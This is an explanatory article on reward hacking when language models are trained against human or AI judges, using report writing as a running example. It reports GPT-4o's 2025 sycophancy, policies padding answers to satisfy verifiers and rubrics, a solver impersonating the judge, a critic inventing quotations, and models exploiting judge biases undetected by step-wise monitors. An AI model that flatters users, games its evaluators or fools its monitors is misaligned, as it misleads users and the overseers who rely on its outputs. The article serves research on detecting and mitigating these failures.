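The evaluators' approval was therefore misleading about both models. A developer who judges a report-writing model only by readers' preferences could reject a version that is right more often and keep one that argues better. The evaluators' doubts about the second model were reasonable, because a good report needs to explain its conclusions. But a reader who can't check a report has to rely on the explanation, and the first model had learned to write persuasive explanations whether or not its answers were correct.

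#### GPT-4o in April 2025

A related failure occurred in ChatGPT after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of helping them. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

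Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without improving the response. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy fits that description. Its statement of 29 April, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its training signals. The company concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

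OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a company's account of one update, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the change came from the ratings. It reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a large audience does not protect against sycophancy.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect under controlled conditions in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a reward model on human preferences, used PPO to optimise Llama-3.1-8B against it, and then measured how often Llama abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed.

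| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |

Sycophancy nearly doubled while the helpfulness score rose steeply, so anyone tracking only helpfulness would have seen a large improvement. Two other models showed the same pattern. The KL penalty reduced the harm but also lowered helpfulness somewhat. This was a better result than Gao and colleagues or Liu and colleagues got with the penalty, but sycophancy stayed well above its starting level.

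Research reports are particularly prone to this kind of failure because the person who asks for one often hopes for a certain answer. Suppose a councillor who campaigned for free buses in Eastmere asks whether they reduced traffic, and then compares two reports. Report A states that they did, while Report B states that they probably made little difference. If she and people like her supply the comparisons, training may teach the model to predict what each reader hopes to hear and to select evidence that supports it. Unlike the users in the sycophancy test, she wouldn't need to disagree with a correct answer, because the report might never contain one.

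## Do checks, rubrics or debate make the judgement safer to optimise?

Checks, rubrics and debate can each make a judge harder to exploit, but no experiment has shown that any of them makes it safe to train against a judge indefinitely. Checks cover only part of a report, and policies have learned to satisfy rubrics while their answers got worse. Debate has the most encouraging result, but that result comes from mathematics. A developer using any of these methods still needs a way to notice when quality stops improving.

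### Checking first and comparing afterwards

The simplest remedy is to let a program check whatever it can before anybody compares the reports. A *gate* is a check that a report must pass to earn any reward. Let g be 1 if the report passes and 0 if it fails, and let p be the reward it earns from comparisons, on a scale that starts at 0. A developer can combine them in two ways:

gated reward = g × p

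additive reward = p + λg

Under addition, a report that cites an invented source loses λ but can make up the loss with a higher score from the judge. The gate prevents this. In the equivalent rule for DPO, the judge's preference decides the label if both reports pass. If only one passes, it becomes the chosen report, and if neither does, the developer drops the pair.

The gate must reject reports only for serious faults. A gate that checks arithmetic would reject Report B on Eastmere's free buses for its wrong percentage, although many careful readers prefer that report. A report with an invented source deserves rejection, but a developer could correct the percentage before the comparison and train on the corrected report.

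Strict gates also work badly on long reports. If each claim independently has a 98 per cent chance of passing, a report with 50 claims passes 36 per cent of the time and one with 200 claims less than 2 per cent. In a group of eight 200-claim reports, all eight would fail about 87 per cent of the time, which would give GRPO no training signal. A developer would have to accept reports in which, say, at least 95 per cent of the claims pass, so the policy could still include some false ones.

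No gate of this kind would catch the unsupported conclusion in Report A, because the report's source and figures would all pass. A policy can also pass more easily by including less that a program can check, since a report without figures has no wrong figures. Requiring certain content, such as traffic counts from at least one other town, prevents this but gives the policy an incentive to include everything that might meet the requirement.

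A *reference-based reward* has the same weakness. It compares a report with an answer or list of findings prepared by experts, so the judge only has to decide, for example, whether the report mentions the fall in Westmere's traffic. This is easier than judging overall quality, but it works only for questions that experts have already answered, and it may penalise a sound report for finding something they missed. If the reward counts only the listed findings that a report includes, padding does not lower the score.

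### Verifiers make exploitable errors too

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the effect of padding on a task where they could calculate the truth. A small language model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role, and a program could work out exactly which of them determined the decision. Apart from penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision, the exact verifier scored an explanation by

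F<sub>1</sub> = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of the cited features that matter and R is the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. If three features matter, an explanation that cites just those three scores 1. One that cites them along with five irrelevant features has P = 3/8 and R = 1, and scores 0.55.

The researchers trained the model against this verifier and against several flawed ones. The sufficiency verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The recall verifier measured R but not P, much like a reference-based reward that doesn't account for additions. The decision verifier checked only whether the model's "allow" or "block" decision was correct.

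| Verifier used in training | Its score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | not applicable | 0.731 |
| Exact | same as the true score | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

When trained against the sufficiency and recall verifiers, the model learned to cite more and more features. With the decision verifier, the model soon got every decision right, so all the explanations in a group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Similarly, a gate that every report passes no longer improves the reports, though it may still stop earlier faults from returning.

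Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training. They gave each verifier pairs of texts with known faults and measured how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. The sufficiency verifier did so 21 per cent of the time and the decision verifier 50 per cent, no better than chance. *Optimistic* verifiers, which score texts too high on average, did more damage than their error rates alone would predict, while random errors mostly weakened the learning signal. The damage varied widely between replications, but the sufficiency verifier did some harm in all ten.

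These results come from models with about 4 billion parameters and a much narrower task than report writing, but the audit would be easy to apply to reports. To test a citation checker, a developer could add irrelevant sources to sound reports, swap some of their figures or delete the comparison with another town, and see whether any of these changes raises the score.

### How policies exploit rubrics

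Rubrics, whether people write them or a model learns to write them from comparisons, can cover qualities that no program can check. But the judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even if the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two failures separately.

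The paper used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. An LLM judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The paper calls this judge a verifier, but its verdicts are still opinions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers but played no part in training.

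#### When the judge is wrong

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share measures how much of the policy's recent progress is false.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, 65% by the end | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
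| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training against the weak judge helped at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, received higher scores from the panel, but their share of rejected credits rose by a similar amount.

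The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. Suppose a rubric for the Eastmere question requires a report to compare the town with one that kept its fares and explain why the two are comparable. A judge might credit a report that makes the comparison but doesn't explain why the towns are comparable, infer an explanation the report never gives, or accept a general remark about regional traffic. The strong judge made about one seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but they were split among the three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

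Some of the strong judge's apparent mistakes may be the panel's mistakes instead. On a separate set of answers, the strong judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did. The weak judge did clearly worse, so the difference between the two training judges is more reliable than the exact rates.

#### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge did not solve the second problem. The researchers had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

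The panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel's instructions for these ratings were to put a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. This probably contributed to the verdict, and different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. But the trained policy's lower factual accuracy in medical advice would be hard to defend.

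Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer included and too little on what it avoided. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 per cent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. The share of claims that were false was not clearly related to how many of the content criteria an answer met, so there may be more errors largely because the answers were longer. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help.

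Rubrics for reports probably have the same imbalance. A rubric can easily require passenger numbers and a mention of another town, but nobody can list every way a report might mislead.

#### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Grading with three expensive models at every check is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable the policy finds these answers with and without the rubric in view:

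gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

This difference, called the *self-internalization gap*, is normally negative. For example, if the two averages are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. As the gap approaches zero, what the policy writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write if it could read it.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score and then levelled off or fell, even though the training reward gave no reason to stop. The practical benefit was modest in the medical runs with the weak judge, where stopping at the training reward's peak would have lost at most 1.8 per cent of the panel's best score, compared with 0.13 per cent for stopping at the gap's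 peak.

This measure can't capture what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the measure kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubrics. The evidence comes from only one training run per setting.

### Using the same rubric differently

#### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy exploits criteria because they earn the same reward at every training step, a developer can vary which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step and scores all the answers to a prompt on those that remain.

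Suppose one report leads its group by 3 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 1.5 points before GRPO normalises the scores. But the first report loses its whole lead half the time, and the second only one time in eight. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than tricks that satisfy one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

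The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training Qwen3 models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table gives the gold judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on questions from other datasets. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
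| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the best scores, and in science every version later lost a large part of its gains. Dropout did make the decline smaller, which helps a developer who doesn't know when to stop training. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and dropping 60 per cent of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly worse score late in training than dropping none.

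Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for clear language and a developer drops each with a probability of 50 per cent, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which improved the results further. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers led to a lower score late in training than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because this puts more optimisation pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

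#### Combining criteria in groups

A weighted sum lets a report make up for a serious omission with several easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests grouping related criteria and giving credit only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. For Eastmere, one group might require a report to state the change in traffic, compare it with the change in another town and draw a conclusion that fits the comparison. Report A meets only the first requirement, so it would earn a third of the credit under an equally weighted sum and none under the grouping.

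Grouping can also leave a policy with little to gain from learning to meet one criterion alone. Suppose that a policy makes the comparison in 5 per cent of its reports and, independently, draws a fitting conclusion in 50 per cent. If it learns to state the change in traffic, that sentence will earn the group's credit in only 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent of reports.

The full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

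| How the criteria became a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the wording can't be the whole problem. But strict grouping may not be necessary, since a single overall score worked about as well as ProRubric. Every form of reinforcement learning in the table left the model less appropriate than before training. SFT on example answers to the same kind of question raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered scores on some other tests.

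The effect depended on the subject. In creative writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with the weighted sum. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, ProRubric scored 61.1, slightly below the weighted sum's 62.9. The paper attributes this to the value of breadth on such questions. Research reports also need breadth, so a developer might use groups for the central argument and a weighted sum for supporting details.

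### Debate

A judge may overlook a mistake that it would recognise if somebody pointed it out. In *debate*, a critic argues against an answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's opinion provides the reward.)

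One policy, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to be both solver and critic. It wrote a solution, then critiqued it under different instructions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes accepted the answer, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run with verified rewards.

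| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Verified rewards | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and verified rewards. This is a gain of only 2 points, and the researchers warn that they overstate its statistical certainty because answers to the same problem are related. More importantly, the critic kept both the judge's verdicts and the policy's answers accurate for much longer after the peak, when the accuracy of both fell without it.

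The policies' behaviour helps to explain the difference. The solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 per cent of its answers contained them when training was 30 per cent complete. Solvers trained with a critic did not learn to do this, though they still skipped steps.

#### The critic can exploit the judge too

In early tests without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long objections. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

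The critic also learned to ignore the standard prompt's instruction to confirm correct solutions. It received more reward for attacking them, so by late training it rarely conceded. When the judge was deliberately made weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Adding a round in which the solver replied kept this judge accurate for longer. Debate also needed more training steps, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

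Two smaller experiments are relevant to comparing reports. In the first, a preliminary test, the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of judging a single one. The policy exploited this judge faster, which suggests that showing a judge a rival answer is not a substitute for criticism. In the second, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned to do this only slowly, so even an honest critic may struggle to persuade a weak judge.

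#### From maths to reports

We can only infer from these results whether debate would help with reports. In maths, a critic can point to a line that the judge can recalculate. A critic of Report A could say that traffic also fell in Westmere, but a judge without the traffic counts couldn't tell whether the critic had made this up. Letting the critic quote only passages that a program can find in the sources would help with such disputes. It wouldn't help when the critic objects that a report should have studied ten towns instead of one, because a critic can always make that objection and no source can settle it.

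### Stopping rules and audits

*Early stopping* is simple when a developer has trusted answers, because they can test each saved version and keep the best. Without trusted answers, the training reward doesn't show when quality has peaked. Another judge's scores are ambiguous too, since a lower score could mean that the version is worse or only that it has moved away from that judge's preferences.

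Stopping training after a fixed number of steps doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise or particular words. Policies clearly exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, beginning at step 68 in the earliest and step 478 in the latest. Stopping at step 200 would have been too late in three of these runs and at least 100 steps before exploitation began in the other three. Exploitation tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. This suggests that policies trained to write reports may start padding them with citations early, because good reports tend to cite sources.

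Wang and colleagues also built an LLM agent that reads the training logs and compares early outputs with late ones. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its best version dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Self-praise is visible in a log, but a reader can't tell that a model is leaving out inconvenient evidence without knowing what that evidence was.

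A judge kept out of training can catch some problems that the logs don't show. The gold judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but the researchers used it only every 20 steps. A held-out judge should come from a different model family and, for reports, have access to the sources. Policies trained against reasoning judges have fooled a gold judge, so approval from such a judge doesn't prove quality. If a developer also uses the judge's scores to choose among many saved versions of a model, the choice favours versions the judge overrates, so somebody else should assess the chosen version.

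Experts can do this by comparing reports from two versions without knowing which is which. Detecting a small decline takes many comparisons. If the newer version's true win rate is 45 per cent, it takes about 400 comparisons to put the expected result two standard errors below an even split. At 10 to 15 minutes each, that is 67 to 100 hours of work. Experts should also check a random sample of claims against the sources, since they miss many errors when they only read the reports. If they find no false claims in a sample of 300, the share of all claims that are false is probably below 1 per cent. At the pace of Huang and colleagues' specialists, checking 300 claims would take about 130 hours.

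A workable stopping rule would combine automatic measures with expert comparisons. The developer could pause training when the held-out judge's score stops rising or citation accuracy falls, then ask experts to compare the last few versions. The experts' choices also provide new labels on the policy's current outputs, which the developer can use to correct the training judge before training resumes. Some of the experts should be new each time, because those who have overlooked a fault once are likely to overlook it again.
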